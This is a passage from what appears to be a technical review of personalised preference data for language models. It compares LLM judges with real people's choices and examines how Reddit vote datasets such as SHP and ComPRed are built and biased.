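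Some designs from 2026 tailor preference labels more closely to individuals. *PACIFIC* (2026) has 1,200 questions tied to high or low levels of the "Big Five" personality traits, each with one answer that fits a stated preference and three that don't. Annotators checked the questions for their own dominant trait. An extravert can judge whether a preference sounds right for an extravert, but two extraverts may still want different answers. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) gives the model examples of an evaluator's earlier judgements instead of a description of the evaluator. It collected 100 judgements on helpfulness and 100 on harmlessness from each of 21 evaluators, so the researchers can compare a simulated choice with the same person's real one.

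*Human or Synthetic?* (2026) uses personas only to vary the opening messages. The open model Qwen-3-32B then votes 32 times on which response is better overall, so the labels don't represent each persona's preferences. The researchers compared a judge with human labels, but that judge was a different model, which they used for evaluation.

Some direct evidence also counts against trusting a model's judgement of what suits a person. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), models received relevant facts about real users, and people judged the resulting answers. They found the personalised answers no better than generic ones in 54.6% of cases, while LLM judges gave inflated scores that matched human preferences poorly.

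### What each design treats as the truth

An LLM judge can flag suspicious labels in any of these datasets, but only people can test the assumption behind the labels, and which people to ask depends on how the dataset was designed.

| Design | What it treats as the truth | Human check that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison (*Personalized Soups*) | GPT-4's verdict on which answer better fits the preference | People choose between the same two answers under the same preference |
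| Aspect scores (UltraFeedback-P) | GPT-4's scores, and the rule that a user follows one aspect | People score the responses on each aspect, then choose overall to reveal their weights |
| Instructed rewriting (RMBoost) | The instruction to make the second response better or worse | People compare the responses without knowing the instruction |
| Stated context (the pairs by Pitis and colleagues) | The criterion that GPT-4 Turbo aimed for in each response | People choose under the criterion without seeing the label, and real users say whether the criterion is theirs |
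| Role play for real people (*WikiPersonas*) | GPT-4's guess about what the person would choose | The person makes the same choices |
| Role play for invented users (ELIP) | GPT-4o's choice, including its unstated weights | People who hold the described preferences make the same choices |

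## Agreement with crowdworkers and with the people being simulated

Jang and colleagues do not report having people check the labels that GPT-4 produced for training. They did have crowdworkers repeat GPT-4's evaluation of the finished models under the same stated preferences, which is the closest they come to testing how GPT-4 applies those preferences. Predicting what a particular person will choose is harder, and several later studies have tested judges on this with real people.

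### Crowdworkers applying the same preferences

The evaluation compared six methods, all based on Tulu-7B:

- plain Tulu-7B, with no preferences in the prompt
- ordinary RLHF, trained on GPT-4's verdicts about general quality
- preference prompting, which puts the user's three preferences in the prompt of plain Tulu-7B
- multitask training, in which Tulu-7B learns to imitate the answers that GPT-4 chose under each preference
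- Prompted-MORL (for "multi-objective reinforcement learning"), a single model trained on all eight combinations of preferences
- Personalized Soups, which merges separately trained models

The 24 crowdworkers judged each preference separately, as GPT-4 did, and the same formula combined their verdicts. They could also answer that both responses were bad, which counted as a tie. GPT-4 made 400 comparisons for each pair of methods, while the human counts total 240, or 30 per simulated user. The table gives each method's average win rate against the other five, with its rank in brackets.

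| Method | GPT-4 | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized Soups | 55.2% (1) | 55.3% (2) |
| Multitask training | 53.0% (2) | 52.2% (3) |
| Prompted-MORL | 52.5% (3) | 58.7% (1) |
| Preference prompting | 51.7% (4) | 44.7% (5) |
| Plain Tulu-7B | 44.0% (5) | 42.4% (6) |
| RLHF | 43.6% (6) | 46.7% (4) |

GPT-4 and the crowdworkers picked the same winner in 13 of the 15 pairwise comparisons of methods. One exception was preference prompting against RLHF, where prompting won 62% of the time when GPT-4 judged and 47% when the crowdworkers did. The other was between the two best methods, where GPT-4 preferred Personalized Soups and the crowdworkers preferred Prompted-MORL.

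Kendall's tau measures how similar two rankings are by taking the share of pairs that both put in the same order and subtracting the share they put in opposite orders. The average win rates agree on 11 pairs and disagree on 4, so tau is (11 − 4) / 15 = 0.47. This looks worse than 13 out of 15 because averaging adds two disagreements. For example, GPT-4 preferred RLHF to plain Tulu-7B in direct comparison, but heavy losses to other methods pulled RLHF's average half a point lower. With only six methods, swapping two neighbours in one ranking changes tau by 0.13, so the exact value doesn't mean much.

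The disagreement over first place could be due to chance. The crowdworkers preferred Prompted-MORL in 86 of the 153 comparisons that had a winner, and GPT-4 preferred Personalized Soups in 174 of 328. If the comparisons were independent, coin flips would split at least as unevenly as the crowdworkers did about one time in seven, and at least as unevenly as GPT-4 did about three times in ten.

Two contests also have different winners in the main tables, which give win rates, and the appendix, which gives counts. In GPT-4's counts, multitask training beats Prompted-MORL by 157 to 147, but Prompted-MORL wins in the main table. In the crowdworkers' total counts, preference prompting beats RLHF by 98 to 82, but RLHF wins in the main table. The separate counts for the eight simulated users in that contest add up to 114 to 66 in RLHF's favour, which matches neither the appendix total nor the main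 table. Averages recomputed from the appendix totals give a tau of 0.60 and make multitask training the crowdworkers' favourite, 0.4 points ahead of Prompted-MORL, with Personalized Soups third. Whether the crowdworkers liked Prompted-MORL best therefore depends on which table is right.

On either set of figures, the crowdworkers liked preference prompting less than GPT-4 did. When Jang and colleagues had GPT-4 ignore the stated preferences and pick the more helpful response, preference prompting did much worse than the other methods, so the crowdworkers may have liked it less because they found it hard to ignore general quality when judging a single preference. If so, some of the disagreement comes from crowdworkers departing from the instructions, which GPT-4 may have followed more closely.

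GPT-4 might also have favoured models trained on its own labels. The researchers even used reward models that had learned from GPT-4 to choose which version of each model to evaluate, based on its average reward on the 50 test prompts. But the main tables show no sign of such a bias, since the crowdworkers gave all three reinforcement learning methods average win rates at least as high as GPT-4 did.

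### Agreement on rankings and on single labels

A judge can rank methods correctly while getting many individual labels wrong. Suppose method A's response truly fits the preferences better than method B's in 70% of comparisons, and the judge is right 60% of the time, whichever response is better. A then wins 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54% of the judged comparisons, so the ranking is correct although 40% of the verdicts are wrong. A more accurate judge can still get the ranking wrong if the contest is close and its errors favour one method. If A truly wins 53% of comparisons and the judge is right 90% of the time, but every error favours B, A's measured win rate falls to 43%.

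Jang and colleagues report win rates, not how often GPT-4 and a crowdworker gave the same verdict on the same two responses. Their evaluation is therefore reasonable evidence that GPT-4 can compare methods, but weak evidence about its labels. *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026) tests these separately for recommender systems. It measures how far each LLM judgement is from the same user's own rating, and computes Kendall's tau between the system rankings that the two sets of judgements produce.

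Other researchers have compared judges with people on individual responses, with very different results. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), people and the open model Qwen2.5-32B scored 2,830 pairs of responses against criteria written for a particular user. They preferred the same response in 97.5% of pairs and opposite ones in nine pairs. In nearly all the others, the judge rated the two responses equally. But the responses in each pair differed greatly in quality, with people giving the better ones an average of 0.97 and the worse ones 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

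*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) required raters to make finer distinctions. Fifty-one participants rated how strongly a response expressed a stated value, and their ratings correlated 0.48 with an LLM judge's. In another of the paper's studies, 52 annotators and the judge rated responses on the same five-point scale. Agreement between the judge and people was low (kappa 0.21), but about twice the agreement between two people (0.10).

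GPT-4's training labels also depend on fine distinctions, so these lower figures are probably a better guide to them than 97.5%.

In *Unsupervised Human Preference Learning*, Shashidhar, Chinta and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4o with people on style, asking both which output best matched a real author's text, such as an email or a product review. Both preferred the researchers' method to all five alternatives, but by different margins. Against a model that had seen a few examples of the author's writing, the method won 62% of the time with GPT-4o and 73% with people. Against a simpler version of itself, it won 63% with GPT-4o and only 52% with people. In interviews, the human evaluators said that one of the rival models had invented important facts, which the automatic evaluation didn't penalise much. This again suggests that people asked about one quality also react to others.

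### Predicting a real person's choice

Nobody can ask a simulated user whether GPT-4 chose correctly. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, used datasets in which real people had described themselves and also given their own ratings, answers or writing. The model received a profile, with details such as age, education and religion, and picked which of two options belonged to that person. (The paper calls the model GPT-4, although its appendix lists a version of GPT-4o.)

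| Dataset | What the model had to pick | With the profile | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | The chatbot response the person rated higher | 72.8% | 68.5% |
| OpinionQA | The person's answer to a survey question | 63.5% | 57.5% |
| Empathetic Conversations | The person's written reaction to a news article | 59.1% | 49.8% |
| Personal Reddit | The comment the person wrote | 94.6% | not tested |

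Random guessing would score 50%. Only PRISM tests preferences between chatbot responses, and there the profile added just four points. GPT-4 could get most of its correct PRISM answers without knowing anything about the person, because one response was better. The researchers had also excluded the closest choices, pairs that the person rated within 10 points of each other on a 100-point scale. The caption for the last column names another model, Command R+, but the figures are probably GPT-4's, because the accompanying results with profiles are identical to GPT-4's.

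The Personal Reddit score stands out because the task is different. That dataset tests whether a model can infer facts about people from what they write. In one example, somebody remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school, which reveals their approximate age. A model that knows the person's age can match the comment to the profile without knowing anything about their tastes. Dong and colleagues compare this to following instructions or checking whether one statement implies another. Including Personal Reddit raises GPT-4's average from 65.1% over the other three datasets to 72.5% over all four.

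### Persona sparsity and stated certainty

Dong and colleagues blame much of the error on what they call "persona sparsity", meaning that a profile often lacks the information a choice depends on. Knowing that somebody is a doctor, for example, doesn't help much in predicting what they like to drink. A longer profile may not help, since nobody knows in advance which details will matter for which question.

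To remedy this, the researchers had the judge output a certainty score from 1 to 100. The top band is for profiles that give direct and explicit evidence of the preference. The researchers then looked at GPT-4's high-certainty answers, using 80 as the threshold.

| Dataset | Accuracy when certain | Share of cases | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 90% (108 of 120) | 12% | 70% |
| OpinionQA | 80% (385 of 480) | 16% | 60% |
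| Empathetic Conversations | 100% (4 of 4) | 1% | 59% |

The accuracy on PRISM is high enough to be useful, but it applies to only about one pair in eight. Getting 1,000 labels of this quality would take more than 8,000 pairs, and the pairs that GPT-4 was unsure about would still have no reliable labels.

The PRISM cases where GPT-4 was certain also seem to be mostly easy ones. When the researchers removed everything from the profile except the person's religion, GPT-4 was still certain in 92 cases, down from 120, and was right in 88% of them. Religion can't explain most of those choices. GPT-4's certainty probably came from the fact that nearly anyone would have preferred the same response, and such pairs are of little use for learning how tastes differ.

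On OpinionQA, the judge's certainty did depend on the profile. When the profile included only religion, the number of certain cases fell from 480 to 10. The threshold works as intended here, although it probably selects people whose opinions are typical of their group. If a conservative held a liberal view on one question, the judge would be certain of the wrong answer.

The same threshold also gives different results for different models. On OpinionQA, GPT-3.5 was certain in 97% of cases and right in 57% of those, no better than in the rest. Command R+ was certain in just two of about 3,000 cases. A developer would therefore need some choices made by real people to set a threshold for each model. Offering a tie as an option didn't solve the problem either, because the models rarely chose it.

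### When other people do the guessing

To see whether people would do better than GPT-4 with the same information, Dong and colleagues showed 300 of the OpinionQA cases to three crowdworkers each. The majority vote was right in 63.3% of cases and GPT-4 in 62.3%. Individual crowdworkers were right 59.6% of the time. On the cases where each was certain, GPT-4 was right 79% of the time and the crowdworkers 71%, but these were different sets of fewer than 50 cases each.

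The equal scores of GPT-4 and the crowdworkers support the view that the profiles contain too little information. If 63% of people with a given profile answer yes to a question, even a perfect guesser who sees only the profile will be right 63% of the time. But equal scores don't prove that GPT-4 had reached that limit, because both GPT-4 and the crowdworkers may have made poor use of the profiles. A statistical model fitted to the answers of many similar people would better show what the profiles can predict, but the study doesn't include one.

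The result is also a reason not to use outside annotators to validate a personalised judge. Two guessers who are each right 63% of the time, with independent errors, would agree only 53% of the time. If they share stereotypes, they will agree more often without being more accurate. In this study, two crowdworkers agreed about 60% of the time, more than the 52% expected from independent errors, so they tended to make mistakes on the same cases.

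Several papers from 2026 still rely on this kind of validation. For *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), nine computer science students read a user's profile and chose the more personalised and useful response. The LLM judge matched their majority choice in 90% of cases, with a kappa of 0.80. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), annotators guessed which of two conversations a user would find more satisfying. They agreed with the judges in 59% of ratings and with each other in 47%. Ties account for part of the disagreement with the judges, since annotators called a tie in 22% of ratings and one of the two judges did so in under 1% of pairs.

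In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), annotators compared answers to coding questions on behalf of an invented user. People and LLM judges agreed on about 90% of comparisons for the original questions. When the questions included the user's own requirements, their agreement fell to 50%, and people agreed with each other only 40% of the time. The sample was small, and some annotators admitted skimming the longest answers.

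### Past choices in place of profiles

Giving the judge better information can help show whether the judge or the profile is at fault. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, using Chatbot Arena and PRISM users' own choices. They kept prompts that seemed open to personal taste and response pairs on which five LLM judges strongly disagreed.

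On these PRISM pairs, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B was right 54.4% of the time with no information about the user, and 53.9% with demographic details and the prompt from Dong and colleagues. The older Llama 3 70B scored 72% on the earlier, unfiltered PRISM pairs, so the choice of pairs probably explains most of the drop. The filter makes some drop inevitable, because judges that disagree can't all be right. Demographic details didn't help the large model on these pairs, where a developer most needs personal labels, but they added about three points for a much smaller model.

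Past choices helped somewhat more. Given a few of the user's earlier choices and its own explanations of them, the 70B model reached 57.8% on PRISM. On Chatbot Arena it rose from 56.7% to 62.0%, though the margin of error there is about four points. A persona that the model wrote from the same choices gave no improvement on its own. This fits the argument that people's preferences are partly implicit, since the persona apparently left out something that was present in the choices.

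*PERSONAJUDGE*, from July 2026, tests the same idea with richer data. Its 32 trained annotators could answer "neutral" instead of choosing the more helpful or more harmless response. Afterwards they watched a replay of their screen activity and explained their reasoning aloud. Four language models then predicted each annotator's other judgements from one to eight examples. With three possible answers, random guessing would score 33%. The first four rows of the table are averages over the models.

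| What the judge received | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Past judgements | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Past judgements and a log of mouse and keyboard activity | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Past judgements and spoken reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| Recommended set-up: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, eight examples with reasons | 58.1% | 55.8% |

The recommended set-up beat the same model without personal examples by 9.9 points on harmlessness and 5.8 on helpfulness. But the researchers tried 64 set-ups, and after correction for that number, only three differed reliably from the unpersonalised judge on harmlessness and none did on helpfulness. The spoken reasons took almost five minutes per judgement, while the judgement itself took about one.

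Some of the improvement has little to do with individual taste. The annotators answered "neutral" in 44% of harmlessness judgements. The unpersonalised judges did so in only 1% or 2%, which rose to between 10% and 20% when they were given examples. A judge that never answers "neutral" can't score above 56% on that task, however much information it has about the person.

To test how much the judges learned about each person, the researchers replaced that person's examples with another annotator's. The person's own examples gave higher accuracy, by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness, so the judges learned something about individuals, but not much. On harmlessness, always guessing a person's most frequent answer worked slightly better than the average simulated judge. On helpfulness, the judge did better than this rule, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

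The majority label of three annotators matched an individual's judgement much more often, in 80% of harmlessness cases and 77% of helpfulness cases. This comparison favours the majority label because the individual's own label is one of the three. At least two of the three labels must match any majority, so agreement could hardly have fallen below 67%.

Accuracy also varied from person to person. On helpfulness, it ranged from 39% to 66% and was lower for people who often disagreed with the other annotators. This is a problem for personalisation, because people with unusual tastes have the most to gain from it and are the hardest to simulate.

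People can be inconsistent in their choices, though Dong and colleagues describe those choices as ground truth that is always accurate. The annotators in *PERSONAJUDGE* didn't judge the same pairs again later, so nobody knows how often they would have repeated their choices. If a person would repeat 80% of their choices between two options, even a perfect judge could match only 80% to 89% of the recorded choices. Newer models may get closer to the limit than the four in this study, which date from 2024 and early 2025.

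### Users who rate answers made for them

Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, compared the usual synthetic evaluation with real users' reactions. They built a tool that infers a researcher's interests from papers they select, suggests ways to tailor a literature report, and then writes it. With synthetic users, an LLM judge preferred the tailored suggestions to generic ones more than 90% of the time. In an early trial, five real users liked the two kinds about equally.

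The researchers then interviewed 21 people for 90 minutes each while they used an improved version. The participants were satisfied with 73% of the profiles, suggestions and reports, but pointed out nine kinds of flaw that the automatic evaluation had missed. For example, some profiles overstated the user's expertise, and some suggestions drifted away from the question. When LLM judges tried to predict the participants' satisfaction, they never did better than always guessing the most common rating. That baseline is hard to beat when most people are satisfied, and the sample was small, but a judge that can't beat it isn't much use for finding the answers that users dislike.

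Such tests are still rare. Balepur and colleagues looked at 31 papers on personalisation from the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading conference. Eighteen used synthetic data about users and 17 used LLM judges, but only two included a study with real end users.

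## How Reddit votes become community preference data

Reddit users vote comments up or down one at a time, so researchers who want preference pairs have to infer them from the comments' scores. A comment's score is 1 plus its upvotes minus its downvotes. Treating the higher-scoring comment as the preferred one works badly, because earlier comments have more time to collect votes.

### Later and still ahead

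The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) corrects for this by including a pair of comments only if the higher-scoring one was posted later, so the earlier comment had more time to collect votes and still scored lower. It has 385,000 pairs from 18 subreddits, on subjects from cooking to legal advice. Kumar and colleagues used the same timing rule for ComPRed, the dataset they built for *COMPO*, and also required the preferred comment to have at least twice as many votes.

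Suppose somebody asks why the sky is blue. The bouncing-ball analogy appears at 9:00 and reaches a score of 40, the derivation appears at 10:00 and reaches 100, and a joke appears at noon and reaches 60.

| Pair | Did the later comment score higher? | SHP | ComPRed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogy and derivation | Yes, 100 to 40 | Derivation preferred | Derivation preferred |
| Analogy and joke | Yes, 60 to 40 | Joke preferred | Dropped, because 60/40 is only 1.5 |
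| Derivation and joke | No | Dropped | Dropped |

The derivation scored 40 points higher than the joke, but it was posted two hours earlier, so the scores don't show which one readers liked better.

In one real example from Stanford NLP, the university's language-processing group, someone on a cooking forum asks for a quicker way to take raspberries apart than using tweezers. A comment suggesting an enzyme scored 340, and a comment posted two seconds earlier scored 166. If the enzyme comment had been posted two seconds before the other one, the rule would have dropped the pair, although so short a head start hardly matters. The losing comment doesn't answer the question but describes how raspberry stains fade from a dress, so readers evidently vote for other reasons as well.

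The rule also makes the preferred comment the later one in every pair, so any sign of lateness in the text predicts the label. Later comments may be longer, because careful answers take time to write, or may refer to earlier ones. A reward model could learn to favour these features even if readers don't care about them.

### ComPRed's communities and filters

Stanford's researchers chose large subreddits where they expected people to value helpful answers with some objective basis. *SHP-2*, Stanford NLP's larger successor dataset, adds data from the question-and-answer network StackExchange. Kumar and colleagues instead looked for communities that discuss similar topics but want different answers. They chose 187 subreddits in five groups: science (71), politics (63), gender and sexuality (37), finance (11) and history (5). The finance group, for example, includes r/personalfinance for general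 advice and r/financialindependence for people who want to retire early.

The resulting 1.37 million training pairs are spread very unevenly across subreddit groups. The gender and sexuality group supplies just over half of them. One of its subreddits, r/childfree, has 114,000 pairs, about four times as many as the whole history group.

Several filters determine which pairs remain.

| Filter | What it removes | Effect on the remaining pairs |
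|---|---|---|
| At least twice as many votes | Close contests | Clearer favourites and fewer divided opinions |
| Neither comment has over five times as many sentences | One-liners against long answers | Length explains less of the preference |
| At most five random pairs per thread | Most pairs from busy threads | A few popular threads can't dominate |
| The post must be a question | News, announcements and other discussion | Prompts are closer to what people ask a chatbot |
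| No links, images or mentions of users | Comments that link to a web page | Fewer answers that cite online sources |
| No pinned, edited or deleted comments, and none by the person who asked | Notices, corrected answers and the asker's own replies | Mostly unrevised answers from other users |

Kumar and colleagues also removed adult and non-English content. The limit per thread matters because 50 comments can form 1,225 pairs.

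The vote filter requires a larger gap in votes between popular comments than between obscure ones. A pair with 300 and 160 votes fails because the ratio is only 1.9, while a pair with 2 and 1 passes with a one-vote difference. SHP excludes pairs like the second by requiring every comment to score at least 2 and every post at least 10. Kumar and colleagues don't mention a minimum score.

For history, the filters probably remove some of the difference that the dataset is meant to capture. r/AskHistorians expects cited sources, but a comment that links to its sources can't enter ComPRed. The subreddit's strict moderators also presumably remove many answers that break its rules before anyone can build a pair from them. If nearly all the remaining answers follow the rules, votes can't show whether the community prefers answers that do.

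### Does the subreddit's name help predict votes?

Kumar and colleagues tested this by training two reward models based on Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta. Both received the question and the comments as input, but only one also received the subreddit's name. The table shows how often each model scored the community's preferred comment higher.

| Group | Test pairs | Without the name | With the name | Gain in points |
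|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 4,263 | 66.1% | 66.2% | 0.1 |
| History | 714 | 64.1% | 65.2% | 1.1 |
| Finance | 6,005 | 65.7% | 66.0% | 0.3 |
| Gender and sexuality | 18,412 | 63.3% | 64.5% | 1.2 |
| Politics | 6,431 | 63.4% | 64.2% | 0.8 |

The gain for history is about eight pairs, so it could easily be chance. The gain for gender and sexuality, about 220 pairs, is less likely to be chance, and it fits the researchers' expectation that the name would help most where communities differ in their values. But even there, the name changes the result for only about one pair in 80.

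Kumar and colleagues suspect that the subreddit's name is often redundant because the question already reveals it. They trained a classifier to guess the subreddit from the post alone, and it recognised r/childfree almost perfectly but r/Conservative poorly. Knowing the community helped their language models less on questions whose subreddit was easy to guess. The effect was statistically significant but tiny. They estimate that raising the classifier's confidence in the right subreddit from 1% to 100% would lower a community-aware model's chance of beating the ordinary model from 50% to about 47%, so redundancy is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

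The way ComPRed samples comments could also explain the small gain. Each pair comes from one thread in one subreddit, so the dataset has almost no cases where two communities voted on the same two comments. Kumar and colleagues illustrate their idea with an immigration question on which liberals and conservatives prefer opposite answers, but a conservative forum may contain few liberal answers to vote down. When both comments suit the forum, the choice between them depends more on wit, clarity or detail, which readers elsewhere may value too. Communities could therefore differ greatly even though the gain is small.

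Much of the voting may also be unpredictable from the text. With a different model, Stanford's researchers got 72% to 73% accuracy on SHP, and between 65% and 80% on individual subreddits. Their subreddits favour factual answers, which probably makes the votes easier to predict. They also warn that a model trained on one subreddit, such as cooking, does poorly on an unrelated one, such as cars. That could reflect different tastes, but the model also hasn't learned much about cars.

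### Early votes influence later ones

Reddit readers can usually see what others thought of a comment before they vote. *Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) tested whether this kind of information changes people's votes, using a social news site that the news agency UPI (2013) described as similar to Digg and Reddit. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months. The researchers gave some comments, chosen at random, an artificial upvote or downvote at the start and tracked what happened to them. Because the choice was random, the quality of the comments couldn't explain any later difference between the groups.

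The artificial upvote made positive ratings 32% more likely. Taylor (2013) reports in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, his own summary of the study, that it raised final scores by 25%. Some readers followed artificial downvotes and others corrected them, and the two reactions cancelled out in the long run. Taylor and his co-authors found little evidence that the upvote had merely attracted more generous voters. They found that the same groups of users voted up more often, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion.

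A 25% boost is too small to get a pair of equally good comments past ComPRed's vote filter. It can matter when the pair is less even, since a comment that would have had 1.6 times the other's votes reaches exactly twice as many with the boost. SHP has no such filter by default, so the boost could decide which comment is preferred when the votes are close. The timing rule gives both datasets some protection, because the earlier comment usually has the first chance to benefit from herding and must still end up with fewer votes. But a later comment can also get a lucky first vote, and some boosts will be larger than the 25% average.

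Stanford's researchers acknowledge that SHP's labels aren't necessarily what independent voting would have produced, and that models trained on them may not generalize to settings where people can't see the scores.

### Jokes, loyalty and silence

Votes also reward qualities that a chatbot's user may not want. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for such qualities in seven preference datasets without a predefined list. Their method finds recurring differences between paired responses, has a language model describe each one, and estimates how much that difference changes a response's chance of being preferred when length stays the same. They left out questions with objectively correct answers.

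In SHP's Reddit pairs, a response that offered anecdotes and encouragement in place of practical guidance was 10 percentage points more likely to win. The increase was 8 points for a definitive answer without qualifications, 7 for slang and informal language, and 3 for a witty one-liner in place of advice. These are correlations, and the one for jokes is small. But SHP draws on these subreddits because people there were supposed to value helpfulness.

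If a community enjoys jokes, its votes for them are a valid record of what it rewards, but a less valid measure of helpfulness, which SHP is meant to capture. Most voters didn't ask the question and don't need the answer, so they lose little by preferring the funny comment.

Group loyalty raises the same issue. ComPRed's politics group includes forums for supporters of Bernie Sanders and Hillary Clinton, where an upvote may express support for the candidate more than an opinion of the answer. The strength of herding in the 2013 experiment also varied with the topic and with whether people were viewing the opinions of friends or enemies.

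Most readers don't vote. By UPI's figures, the comments in the experiment had more than 10 million views and 308,515 ratings, or at most about three ratings per 100 views. One person can account for several views, so this isn't the share of people who vote, but voters could still differ a lot from readers who don't vote. Reddit's users are also disproportionately male and from developed, Western, English-speaking countries, as Stanford's researchers note.

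### Disagreement inside a community

A single score doesn't measure how divided a community is. A comment with 69 upvotes and no downvotes scores 70, while one with 200 upvotes and 170 downvotes scores 31. If the first was also posted later, both datasets label it as preferred, even though nearly three times as many people upvoted the second. The scores also don't show whether anyone saw both comments. Kumar and colleagues treat each community as having one taste because Reddit doesn't release individual votes, and they list this as a limitation.

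Votes may still be worth using because they may contain preferences nobody can state. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, using 317 million existing judgements of 2.8 million texts, including upvotes on short stories and jokes. They compared a model that learned directly from the texts and judgements with one that saw only scores on explicit criteria, extracted from the same data by language models and other methods. Explicit criteria accounted for at least 85% of the preference in coding, maths, journalism and law, but only 61% to 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. Community votes were the hardest kind of shared preference to put into words, and the unexplained part tended to grow with the number of people judging.

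This supports Kumar and colleagues' view that some community preferences are implicit. It also suggests that stated criteria can explain most of what is predictable if researchers derive them from the votes instead of choosing three factors in advance. *PrefPalette*, which also models subreddit votes, combines the two approaches by using named attributes. Spangher and colleagues don't claim to have proved that the remainder is unspoken taste. They tried to exclude irrelevant influences, such as the time of day a post was made, but ruling out all of them is difficult.

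### Choices collected on purpose

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by asking people directly. PRISM (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024) and Community Alignment, collected at Meta (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025), record who made each choice.

| | ComPRed | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Anonymous voters in a subreddit | 1,500 crowdworkers, including census-representative UK and US samples | 3,603 paid annotators in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India |
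| Who wrote the texts | Reddit users | 21 language models | Language models, mostly prompted to vary their values |
| Comparisons | 1.37 million for training | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| People per prompt | However many voted | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
| Individual choices visible | No | Yes | Yes |

PRISM's participants got no guidelines on what makes a good answer, so their ratings reflect their own standards. But they could only choose among answers the models had written, and Zhang and colleagues argue that these answers were too alike. They showed 15,000 people in five countries answers that expressed different values, and people's choices varied widely within each country. But the 21 models they tested all leaned towards secular values and self-expression when they answered in English. The models' answers matched only 41% of people's preferences.

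The Community Alignment researchers give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people want an answer that draws on their faith and others want a secular one. If every candidate answer is secular, the data can't show this difference, no matter who chooses between them. The researchers therefore had a model write several answers at once that represented diverse values. In their tests, this raised the share of answer sets with at least one traditional answer from 15% to 60%. Reddit comments may vary more than model answers, but they also lack some views if people with unwelcome views avoid a forum.

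Labels from different sources sometimes contradict each other. Movva and colleagues found that informality and jokes helped a response on Reddit but hurt it in PRISM and in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of people's choices between model-written answers. Responses lost 8 points for definitive opinions in PRISM but gained 8 for definitive answers on Reddit. The people, the questions and the writers of the answers all differ between the datasets, so the comparison can't isolate differences in taste between Reddit users and paid annotators. For example, PRISM's participants often discussed subjects such as abortion and religion, where even someone who enjoys a stranger's blunt opinions in a cooking forum may not want them from a chatbot.

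Individual records can also reveal a minority preference that a total would hide. In Community Alignment, using paragraphs instead of bullet points was the least popular feature overall. Because the data identify each annotator, Movva and colleagues could estimate that 18% of them preferred paragraphs. ComPRed can't support such an estimate for any subreddit. But Community Alignment groups people by characteristics such as country, age and gender, and people who share these don't necessarily share a forum's norms.

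## GPT-4's predictions compared with community preferences

Kumar and colleagues had GPT-4 predict Reddit votes to test whether their community-aware model suited each subreddit better than an ordinary one, because no users had voted on the models' newly written answers. Other researchers have since tested such predictions on comments whose scores are known, and language models used as judges usually do much worse than models trained on the votes.

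### GPT-4 in place of a subreddit's voters

Kumar and colleagues trained four versions of Llama 2 7B. All four learned to imitate the preferred comments, and two were then trained with DPO on the preference pairs. With and without DPO, one version had the subreddit's name in its prompt and the other didn't. For every held-out question, GPT-4 received the subreddit's name and two answers in random order, and predicted which would get more upvotes there, with no option to call a tie.

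GPT-4's instructions were to choose the answer that the subreddit would upvote more, but also to evaluate "quality and relevance", and they mentioned a leaderboard of "accurate and human-preferred answers". GPT-4 may therefore have given general quality more weight than the subreddit's taste. It also got no description of the subreddit or examples of popular comments, so it had to rely on what it had already learned about the community.

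The third column of the table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the DPO model with the subreddit's name to the one without it. For the last column, the model with the name answered the questions again, but its prompt named a random subreddit from the same group.

| Group | Questions | Name against no name | Wrong name against right name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 2,780 | 56.7% | 47.8% |
| Science | 3,013 | 55.6% | 44.2% |
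| History | 591 | 62.3% | 43.8% |
| Politics | 2,937 | 59.7% | 41.2% |
| Gender and sexuality | 9,158 | 55.0% | 46.1% |

The wrong-name test is the better controlled of the two because the same model wrote both answers. The model's answers changed with the name, usually in a direction that GPT-4 associated with the right community.

The size of the advantage is harder to interpret, because it nearly disappears when the two DPO models are each compared with the same third model. In history, the community-aware model beat the ordinary DPO model 62% of the time. But against the imitation model given the subreddit's name, the community-aware model won 64.8% of comparisons and the ordinary one 65.4%. In the other groups, their win rates against that imitation model also differed by about half a point or less. If GPT-4 had ranked all the answers on a single scale, as the Bradley–Terry formula assumes,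 the community-aware model should have beaten the imitation model in history about 76% of the time. GPT-4 probably weighed different features in different comparisons, so the 62% win rate against the ordinary model doesn't imply a general advantage of that size.

### Human guesses about the same answers

Kumar and colleagues couldn't recruit enough community members to judge the answers, so they hired Reddit users who resembled the members, such as women for r/AskWomen and conservatives for r/Conservative. Of these annotators, 58% used the subreddit at least occasionally and 13% used it daily. Those new to a subreddit browsed it for five to ten minutes before judging. Three people judged each of 239 pairs of answers from eight subreddits, which gave 717 annotations.

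The annotators chose the community-aware model's answer in 46.5% of annotations and the ordinary model's in 37.1%. Excluding ties, the community-aware model's win rate was 56%, similar to its win rate when GPT-4 was the judge. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of the annotators 69.8% of the time.

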